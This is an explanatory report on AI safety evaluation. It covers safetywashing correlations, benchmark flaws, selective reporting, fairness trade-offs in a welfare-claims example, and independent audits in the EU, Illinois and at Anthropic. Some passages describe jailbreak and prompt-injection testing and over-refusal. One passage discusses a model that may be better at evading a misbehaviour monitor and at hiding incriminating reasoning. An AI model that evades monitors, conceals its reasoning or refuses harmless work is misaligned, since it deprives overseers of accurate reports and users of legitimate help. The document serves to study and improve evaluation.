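- Harness: GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one harness and 51.3% with another, at the same level of reasoning effort.
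- Reliability: in repeated runs of five agents, some were more consistent than others.
- Confidence: those five agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%.

An old test can also still catch regressions even if some answers in its key are wrong, because these errors affect the scores before and after a change in much the same way. Contamination is a bigger problem, since a model that has memorised the answers may keep its score even if its ability declines.

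Old tests can also help compare weaker and cheaper models. On the second version of SWE-bench Pro, systems below the frontier scored from 87.2% to 97.5%, but on 51 harder tasks their scores varied more widely, from 52.9% to 88.2%. Dan and colleagues chose those tasks partly because several model families had failed them, so the tasks might be easier for a new model from another family.

Researchers may also keep an old test to compare versions of their own system. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed 113 faulty tasks from SWE-bench Pro and kept the other 618 fixed to compare stages of training. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) still used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 50 from SWE-bench Verified. The 50 were the same tasks an earlier study had used, which makes the two studies easier to compare. But with so few tasks, the score of a system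 that solves half of them has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so only a large improvement would be detectable.

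## Checking whether a safety score measures safety

An up-to-date, error-free test can still measure something other than safety. If a "safety" score rises whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can present an ordinary capability gain as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed checking for this by measuring how closely each safety score correlates with general capability across many models.

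### Correlating safety with capability

The method has six steps:

1. Run every model on a set of capability benchmarks and put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. Standardise each column, so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise the benchmarks with the widest range of scores would count most.
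3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model.
4. Work out this weighted sum for each model. The result is the model's capability score.
5. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale if necessary so that a higher score means safer.
6. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

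If all 12 benchmarks had equal weight, a model one standard deviation above average on each would have a capability score of about 3.5. The strongest chat model in the study, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, scored 4.85, and the weakest, a very small Qwen model, scored −7.56. This single score accounted for 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among chat models.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

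ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose five models have these ranks, where 5 is the highest:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The maximum is 1, so the safety ranking closely follows the capability ranking here. But five models is a very small sample. Five of the 120 possible safety rankings would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a correlation this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

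Ren and colleagues analysed 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models. They also correlated safety scores with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models. This check doesn't depend on their choice of capability benchmarks, and it mostly gave similar results.

### Which safety tests followed capability

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at how well the capability benchmarks correlated with one another, and found an average of 0.675. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability.

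| What the test is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in supervising models that outperform people | QuALITY, GPQA | 0.89, 0.78 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval, BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.33, −0.37 |
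| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) | HarmBench, with three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not seeking power or causing harm in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

You can't reliably tell from a test's name which group it belongs in. BBQ, for example, has ambiguous questions, which don't contain enough information to answer, and disambiguated ones, which do. The correlation was −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the disambiguated ones. BBQ included the disambiguated questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety metric.

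WMDP safety scores have a strong negative correlation with capability. A developer can't improve them just by making a model more capable, so Ren and colleagues consider the test resistant to safety-washing. But a weak model can score well because it knows very little about anything, and its developer could advertise that score as the result of careful safety work.

Sometimes the scoring rule causes the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy. In a simplified case where a model always states the same confidence, it is:

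Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers the model gets right and c is its stated confidence. A lower score is better. A model that is right 90% of the time with a stated confidence of 80% scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time with a stated confidence of 60% scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The first model scores better despite being worse calibrated, because it is more accurate.

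Across chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure that keeps only the calibration term correlated at 0.20. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy changes little.

### Newer studies

These results come from old models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). They ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks, and dropped eight of the 56 because the models' scores barely differed or the answer format made the rankings unreliable. They then asked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly, and whether benchmarks with different labels rank them differently.

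Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Refusal tests were an exception, and seem to measure something that capability tests miss. Models that were better at refusing dangerous requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model refuses harmless ones.

BBQ again looked like a reasoning test. On average, its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or just because it reasons badly.

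This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that most bias tests correlate only weakly with capability. Both can be right, because bias tests correlate so weakly with one another that even a modest correlation with capability can be stronger.

Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. One multiple-choice refusal test was grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests that use free-form answers. Format may explain some of the 2024 results, since GPQA, QuALITY and that version of TruthfulQA are all multiple-choice, like most of the capability benchmarks. It can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench uses written answers and still had a correlation of 0.79.

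*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and decides whether each is unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that models judged harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. So whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on how evaluators score the same answers.

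Their study also shows that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, R-Judge results had a correlation of −0.64 with those of another safety test, AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Objections to the method

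A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A hospital needs a model that gives true answers, whether that comes from a special training method or from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues are mainly advising on research priorities. They argue that if a property improves with capability anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away as models improve. That is reasonable if the trend continues, but it doesn't help people who have to use today's models.

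A low correlation doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Scores assigned by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero.

A more serious difficulty is that newer models tend to be more capable and have usually also had more safety training. Capability and safety training could therefore rise together over time even if neither affects the other. Shash42 raised this problem in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the paper, and added that someone could artificially lower a correlation by choosing more models with extra safety training.

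An invented example with six models shows how misleading the overall figure can be:

| Generation | Capability ranks | Safety ranks | Correlation within the generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | −0.5 |
| Newer | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 4 | −0.5 |

Within each generation, the more capable models tend to be less safe. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.66.

Adamk, one of the paper's authors, replied that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't establish a causal link. He called them a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. He also said the method makes most sense for models trained in similar ways, or even for a single family.

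Some of the data weaken this objection. Base models, which haven't had post-training, still showed high correlations for QuALITY (0.91), GPQA (0.80) and TruthfulQA (0.70), so extra safety training in newer models probably doesn't explain those results. Desai and colleagues also split their models into those released before and after October 2024, and their findings held in both groups.

For jailbreaks, the critics have a stronger case. With human-written attacks, the correlation was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. A new training method could plausibly change the correlation again.

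A correlation between rankings also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose five models, in order of capability, score 50.0%, 50.2%, 50.4%, 50.6% and 50.8% on a safety test with 500 questions. The rank correlation is 1, but each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. A gain of 0.8 points would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough, and if a safety method raised the score to 70%, the improvement would be obvious.

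Another commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested reporting the variation in scores alongside the correlation. Adamk agreed that this would express the idea more naturally. The paper notes that most models scored near 100% on one test of moral choices, and that MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models.

### Comparing a model with and without the safety measure

A stronger design keeps capability the same and changes only the safety intervention. The evaluators test one model with and without the intervention, and run capability tests on both versions to check that their capabilities match.

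Suppose the developer of Wren, the imagined model from the testing schedule, announces that its safety score has risen from 60% to 86%. The developer also has the new model from before it received a new kind of safety training:

| Version | Capability score | Safety score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Wren | 55% | 60% | 4% |
| New Wren without the training | 70% | 72% | 4% |
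| New Wren with the training | 70% | 86% | 5% |

Of the 26-point gain, 12 points came with the new model and 14 with the safety training. The last column matters because a model can raise many safety scores by refusing everything. If the trained version refused 30% of harmless requests, the 14 points would be much less impressive.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 allows this kind of comparison because, according to their *System Card* (2026), the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator with access to both could run the same attacks on each and attribute any difference in results to Fable's extra safeguards. This would not measure the effect of safeguards that both versions share.

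The design is harder to use when safety work runs throughout training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment improvements ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. There may be no otherwise identical version of Astra without these improvements, and training one would be very expensive. Developers could make the comparison on smaller models, although the effect might differ at full size.

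Where no matched pair exists, evaluators can adjust for capability statistically. Wang and colleagues removed the part of each safety ranking that MMLU and GPQA scores could predict, then compared what was left. AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. The adjustment covered only knowledge, not skills such as planning or using tools.

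Ren and colleagues doubt that an agreement to hold the model constant would last. They write that earlier robustness researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. They prefer tests with the control built in, such as the calibration measure that leaves out accuracy. But such a control seems hard to build into a test of, say, sabotage, so evaluators will probably also need matched comparisons.

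### Other routes to safety-washing

A safety claim can mislead even if the score is unrelated to capability. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants. Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people assume research is about safety because a safety team published it.

**Selective reporting.** Suppose a new model is as safe as the old one, and its developer runs 20 independent safety tests. If each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The developer could then publish that result and leave out the rest. The choice of test can also mislead readers when no result is due to luck. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, although it behaves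 like a reasoning test.

**Outdated tests.** If every recent model scores 99% on a test, the test is saturated, and each new model can pass it and look safe. Companies have reasons to keep such tests, but they sometimes drop them. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take control of an agent) in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models had saturated them. Another test in the card is also saturated, since Astra already scores 99.99% on it.

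**Undisclosed test conditions.** A model might refuse 99% of dangerous requests with a filter switched on and 80% without it. The first figure would badly mislead a business that uses the model without the filter. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit inspired by the work of Ren and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in academic claims about capability and proposes a standard for reporting model versions and elicitation methods. Public corrections also help. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card records that the company revised the model's HealthBench results on 22 September because it had set up the earlier test wrongly.

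**A pass that the test couldn't have failed to give.** On R-Judge, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 out of 1. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. The main score, called F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. If u is the share of records that are unsafe, the constant answer scores:

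F1 = 2u / (1 + u)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, this comes to 0.690. Evaluators can easily catch this fault by running a few trivial strategies, such as "always refuse" or "always answer unsafe", before they test real models.

A similar problem arises if a model gets better at hiding what it does. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If both models misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often.

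There is no evidence that this happened. OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. Still, the number of flags would be more convincing with an estimate of how many planted cases the monitor catches for each model.

A company can also change what counts as failing. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from significantly helping attackers to replacing scarce, world-leading experts. The newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.8* argues that this makes the threshold harder to reach, and that Anthropic's system card was wrong to call the change a clarification. Companies may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a model that stays below the new one might have crossed the old one.

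### A checklist for safety claims

Six questions cover most of these problems. The table applies them to two claims from 2026. OpenAI claimed that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", and Anthropic claimed in its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". The table gives the evidence from the jailbreak section of Astra's card, while for Opus 5 it gives the evidence that such a claim needs.

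| Question | Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol | Opus 5 has no new concerning properties |
|---|---|---|
| What is the construct? | Refusing to give harmful help under attack | A list of the properties that evaluators looked for |
| Which version of the test? | One fixed set of prompts for all the models, plus attackers that adapt to each model | The same tests for Opus 5 and the model it is compared with |
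| How hard did testers try? | They switched off production safeguards and used some attackers that had played no part in training | Serious attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and checks for evaluation awareness |
| How uncertain is the result? | The fixed test has 95% intervals | An upper limit on how often bad behaviour could occur unseen |
| Has anyone outside confirmed it? | OpenAI mentions external testing, but these scores are its own | Tests by another organisation with enough access |
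| What would have counted as failure? | Any unsafe help within the allowed number of attempts, with no pass mark for the model overall | Named behaviours and rates, chosen before testing |

OpenAI's claim does fairly well, but the fixed prompts favour Astra. OpenAI says it expected earlier GPT models to do badly because attacker models wrote the prompts to get past them. As an extreme example, suppose two equally robust models each fail independently on a random 10% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores about 90%.

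The adaptive test is better evidence, because the attackers can look for each model's own weaknesses. It is also much harder to pass. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of breaking a model, the model withstands 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, so it is likely harder to jailbreak than Sol, though the fixed test probably exaggerates the difference.

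OpenAI believes that its robustness training caused the improvement. Greater capability alone probably doesn't explain it, since jailbreak resistance didn't rise with capability in the 2024 data. Astra also doesn't seem to have improved by refusing everything, because OpenAI reports that it turns down fewer harmless requests as well. The best way to check OpenAI's explanation would be to test a version of Astra without the robustness training.

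Anthropic's claim is harder to test because it is about an absence. It also depends on Anthropic's earlier judgment that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, and on its description of Opus 5 as no more capable overall. Using earlier work this way is sensible, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. A model that is no more capable overall can also be better at one dangerous thing, such as hiding its intentions.

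A worrying trait that both models share wouldn't count as "new". Even if Opus 5 did nothing wrong in 1,000 realistic chances to misbehave, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehavior would be about 0.3%, which is up to 30,000 incidents in 10 million similar tasks.

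## Questions that testing cannot settle, and who should answer them

Whether anyone should use a model that might misbehave in up to 30,000 of 10 million tasks depends on what the tasks are, who would bear the harm, and what people would do without the model. Critics of techno-solutionism argue that AI researchers often skip such questions or treat them as technical ones.

### The solutionism critique

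*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" for computer scientists who try to build fairness into software. In the solutionism trap, designers overlook the possibility that the best solution does not involve technology. They start with a model and gradually consider more of its social setting, but never ask whether anyone should build the model.

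Selbst and colleagues' main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. A team could improve the predictions for years without considering a policy of releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes, which would make many of the predictions unnecessary. Selbst and colleagues are most doubtful about starting with technology when people still dispute what fairness means or when the setting is too complex to model.

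In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called the technical agenda of AI safety inadequate. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in it while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it.

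Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick goes further in a 2025 commentary, *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, which objects to treating artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work) as inevitable. Societies have limited research into nuclear weapons and human embryos, so Pi thinks they could also debate whether to pursue this technology at all. But a developer can prepare for a danger without thinking it inevitable, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The criticism applies better to governments that pay for testing but never hold that debate.

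These critics all suspect that people who test a system assume someone should build it. The criticism is fair for a benchmark that ranks five models, because "use none of them" isn't a possible result. It is less fair for an uplift study, where the group without AI may do better, although researchers can compare the groups only on outcomes they thought to measure.

The critics have a stronger case when they argue that thresholds contain value judgements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before its final passage, defines a "catastrophic risk" as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. No experiment could show that the threshold should be 50 people rather than 20. The definition also excludes harms such as a benefits system wrongly cutting off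 thousands of people one at a time.

Whoever sets such definitions also influences whose views are heard. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a field's boundaries affect which researchers count as experts and take part in public debate. If "safety" covers only catastrophes, a virologist will probably be invited to take part, but a benefits adviser won't. Pi adds that many evaluation organisations share funders with the policy institutes that recommend evaluation. This is a possible conflict of interest, but Pi offers little direct evidence that it has changed any results.

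### An AI system for deciding welfare claims

Suppose a government agency wants an AI system to decide claims for a disability benefit. Evaluators could run it on 2,000 past claims that experienced officials have independently reassessed, and count how often it refuses eligible people in each age group. They could also test unusual inputs, such as a claim from someone with two rare conditions or a medical letter with a missing page. The results would be worth knowing before the agency signed a contract.

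Now suppose the tests produce these results:

| | Claimants over 50 | Claimants under 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 800 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Ineligible people refused | 180 of 200 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Eligible people refused | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Refusals that are correct | 180 of 200 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |

The company selling the system could call it fair, because a refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups. A claimants' group could call it unfair, because an eligible younger person is four times as likely to lose out. Both have their figures right. The quantities depend on one another:

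wrongful refusal rate = c × [(1 − s) / s] × [(1 − v) / v]

Here s is the share of the group that is eligible, c is the share of ineligible people the system refuses, and v is the share of refusals that are correct. If the groups have the same c and v but different s, their wrongful refusal rates must also differ, unless every refusal is correct. Engineers could lower the younger group's wrongful refusal rate to 2.5%, but about 97% of the refusals in that group would then be correct, compared with 90% for older people, so a refused older claimant would have more reason than a younger one to doubt the decision.

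The same kind of dispute arose over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. As Selbst and colleagues recount, journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics can show that two definitions of fairness conflict, but people have to choose between them.

They also have to choose how many errors of each kind to accept. Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims a year and the system has two settings. The strict one would refuse 5,000 eligible people and pay 2,000 ineligible ones, while the lenient one would refuse 2,000 and pay 6,000. If each wrongful payment costs $5,000, the strict setting saves $20 million but refuses 3,000 more eligible people, or about $6,700 saved for each of them. The calculation can't settle whether that saving justifies leaving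 a disabled person without the benefit.

Claimants may also be entitled to a hearing, as in the earlier example of housing-benefit appeals. Selbst and colleagues point out that whether a decision is legal often depends on how someone reached it. An employer who fires a worker because of their race breaks the law, though firing the same worker for another reason may be legal.

A legislature and the courts should therefore decide whether a machine may refuse a claim and who may appeal to a human. Evaluators can still help by measuring how appeals work in practice. If only 4% of 5,000 wrongly refused people appeal and all of them win, the agency will see 200 successful appeals and may think its system is nearly perfect.

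Evaluators would need to study the office as well as the software. Officials might accept every recommendation, or overrule the system mainly for claimants they find sympathetic. In either case, the error rates measured in the laboratory would no longer hold. A field test could detect this. If officials were judged on speed and error rates, they might also gradually stop helping people complete their claims, which would be harder to notice.

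### The case for testing

Without tests, the agency would have only the seller's word that the system works. It might also know very little about how accurate its own officials are. Suppose they wrongly refuse 12% of eligible people and the system would refuse 6%. With 60,000 eligible claimants a year, rejecting the system on principle would mean 3,600 more wrongful refusals a year. Selbst and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they want designers to compare a tool with existing human decisions as well as with other policies.

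Measurement has also exposed many of the harms that critics care about, so a government that wanted to hide those harms would have good reason to stop measuring them. ProPublica's analysis couldn't settle which definition of fairness should apply to COMPAS, but it gave people figures to argue about. Housing audits also used measurement to uncover discrimination against Black buyers and tenants.

Consulting the public also has problems. Pi praises the consultation for France's AI Action Summit, which gathered over 10,000 contributions from citizens and 200 experts worldwide, but acknowledges that European and American views predominated. More responses from the same places wouldn't have corrected this. In the welfare case, the people with the most severe disabilities may be the least able to attend a meeting. A majority of taxpayers might also accept a high error rate that would never affect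 them. Paying claimants and visiting them at home would help more of them take part, but protecting a minority from the majority is mostly a job for the courts.

An unnamed attendee at a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that a broader definition could mix political subjects such as content moderation with non-political ones such as bioweapons. People can agree more easily on a test for bioweapons because hardly anyone wants others to have them. But someone still has to decide how much risk of helping an attacker is acceptable in exchange for a model that is useful to medical researchers.

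In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) see significant overlap in the outcomes that critics and defenders of testing want. After a workshop described by Stanford Ethics in Society, Lazar called for combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies before full deployment. The main remaining disagreement is about whether someone must decide that a system is worth building before testing begins, and whether that person can reject it.

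For the disability benefit, it makes sense to make that decision first. The legislature might let the system approve claims but leave every refusal to an official. Evaluators would then test this narrower system, and the legislature would see the error rates before the agency could launch it. A claimant would never lose money because of a machine's decision alone, and officials would have more time for difficult cases.

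### Who runs the tests, and who pays

A legislature can still make a bad decision if its figures come from people with a stake in them. Each possible tester has a different weakness:

| Who | Access | Independence | Skill | Continuity of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full | Weak, as they judge their own product | They know the model best | Secure while the company does well and wants the work |
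| Contracted evaluators | Whatever the developer grants | At risk if they need the next contract or continued access | Often high, but with few staff | Varies with contracts and donors |
| Public institutes | By agreement, or by law where one exists | Free of companies, but not of ministers | Hard to maintain against industry salaries | Depends on government budgets |
| Standards bodies | Usually little, as they write methods and don't run tests | Varies, as companies may be members | Broad, but agreement can be slow | Steadier if many members pay |

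According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, outside evaluators can typically send a model questions but can't examine its internal workings. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may soften its criticism to keep its limited access.

Governments and companies have begun to address these weaknesses, though only some of the arrangements are legally binding:

| Arrangement | Legal force | Progress |
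|---|---|---|
| The European Commission's own evaluations | Binding | The Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2026 |
| Qualifications for evaluators that companies hire under the EU Code of Practice | The Code is voluntary | The AI Office asked experts for their views in June 2026 |
| EU evaluation standards taskforce | None, as it is a proposal | Two bodies that could house it now exist |
| Illinois audits | Binding from 2028 | Illinois enacted the law in July 2026 |
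| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Anthropic announced access for six METR staff in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | OpenAI has promised a similar approach |

### Europe's rules for outside evaluators

The European Commission's own evaluations have the strongest legal backing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and ask for as much access as the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the testing, so the developer can't learn the questions.

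When the Commission appoints independent experts for this work, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. These rules could make it harder to find skilled people, because many evaluators gained their experience by working for developers. However, the regulation doesn't automatically exclude anyone who has had such a contract.

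Different requirements will apply to evaluators that companies choose themselves. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. The AI Office was therefore still gathering advice almost a year after the Code appeared. Without a clear standard, a company could choose a friendly evaluator with little experience.

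The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024 would address this by vetting outside evaluators, reviewing them periodically (for example, once a year), and auditing the results of tests by companies, the AI Office and others. It is modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They suggested placing it within either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, both created by the AI Act.

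The panel and the forum now both exist. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* reports that the panel will have 60 experts and the forum 174 members from universities, civil society and industry. The panel's work includes giving opinions on assessment methods, which is part of the taskforce's purpose, but this is a much weaker power than vetting evaluators. It would be safer to place the taskforce within the panel, because the European Commission (2025) required panel applicants to be independent of AI providers throughout their term, whereas a taskforce within the forum could include people from industry.

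Paskov and colleagues also list ways the plan could fail. The taskforce might not be able to match industry salaries, its procedures might be too slow, and extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators. Official standards could make people think the risks are under control when they aren't. Even a well-run taskforce of technical experts would be the wrong body to decide whether a machine should refuse a disability claim.

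### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the only American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California and New York only require such companies to describe their own policies on using outside assessors. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

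The bill's text before passage addresses several weaknesses of contracted evaluators. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to relevant technical expertise and gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can still restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

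The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor judges only whether the company has substantially complied with that framework and with the law's other requirements, so a company with a lax threshold could pass. The audit would be good evidence that the company keeps its commitments, but someone else would have to decide whether those commitments are strict enough.

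The public will see a redacted report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026 and has started to provide it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and METR can publish its assessments without prior approval.

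Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the middle tier can publish without permission but have less access than METR. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR similarly needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

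Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic's commitment is also voluntary, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Access alone isn't enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

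OpenAI has made less visible progress. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports only that OpenAI has promised a similar approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord, but the accord's pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators is voluntary.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, showed how much a company can still withhold. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic had said its redaction rights were limited to narrow categories agreed in advance. METR reports that for this assessment they covered any non-public information. This may be because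 the assessment had separate terms.

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used these rights and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Outsiders still can't check METR's reasoning, which is a serious limitation because METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A public body with the right to read the full version could check that reasoning without giving competitors the information. Illinois could add such a right to its law before the first audits in 2028.
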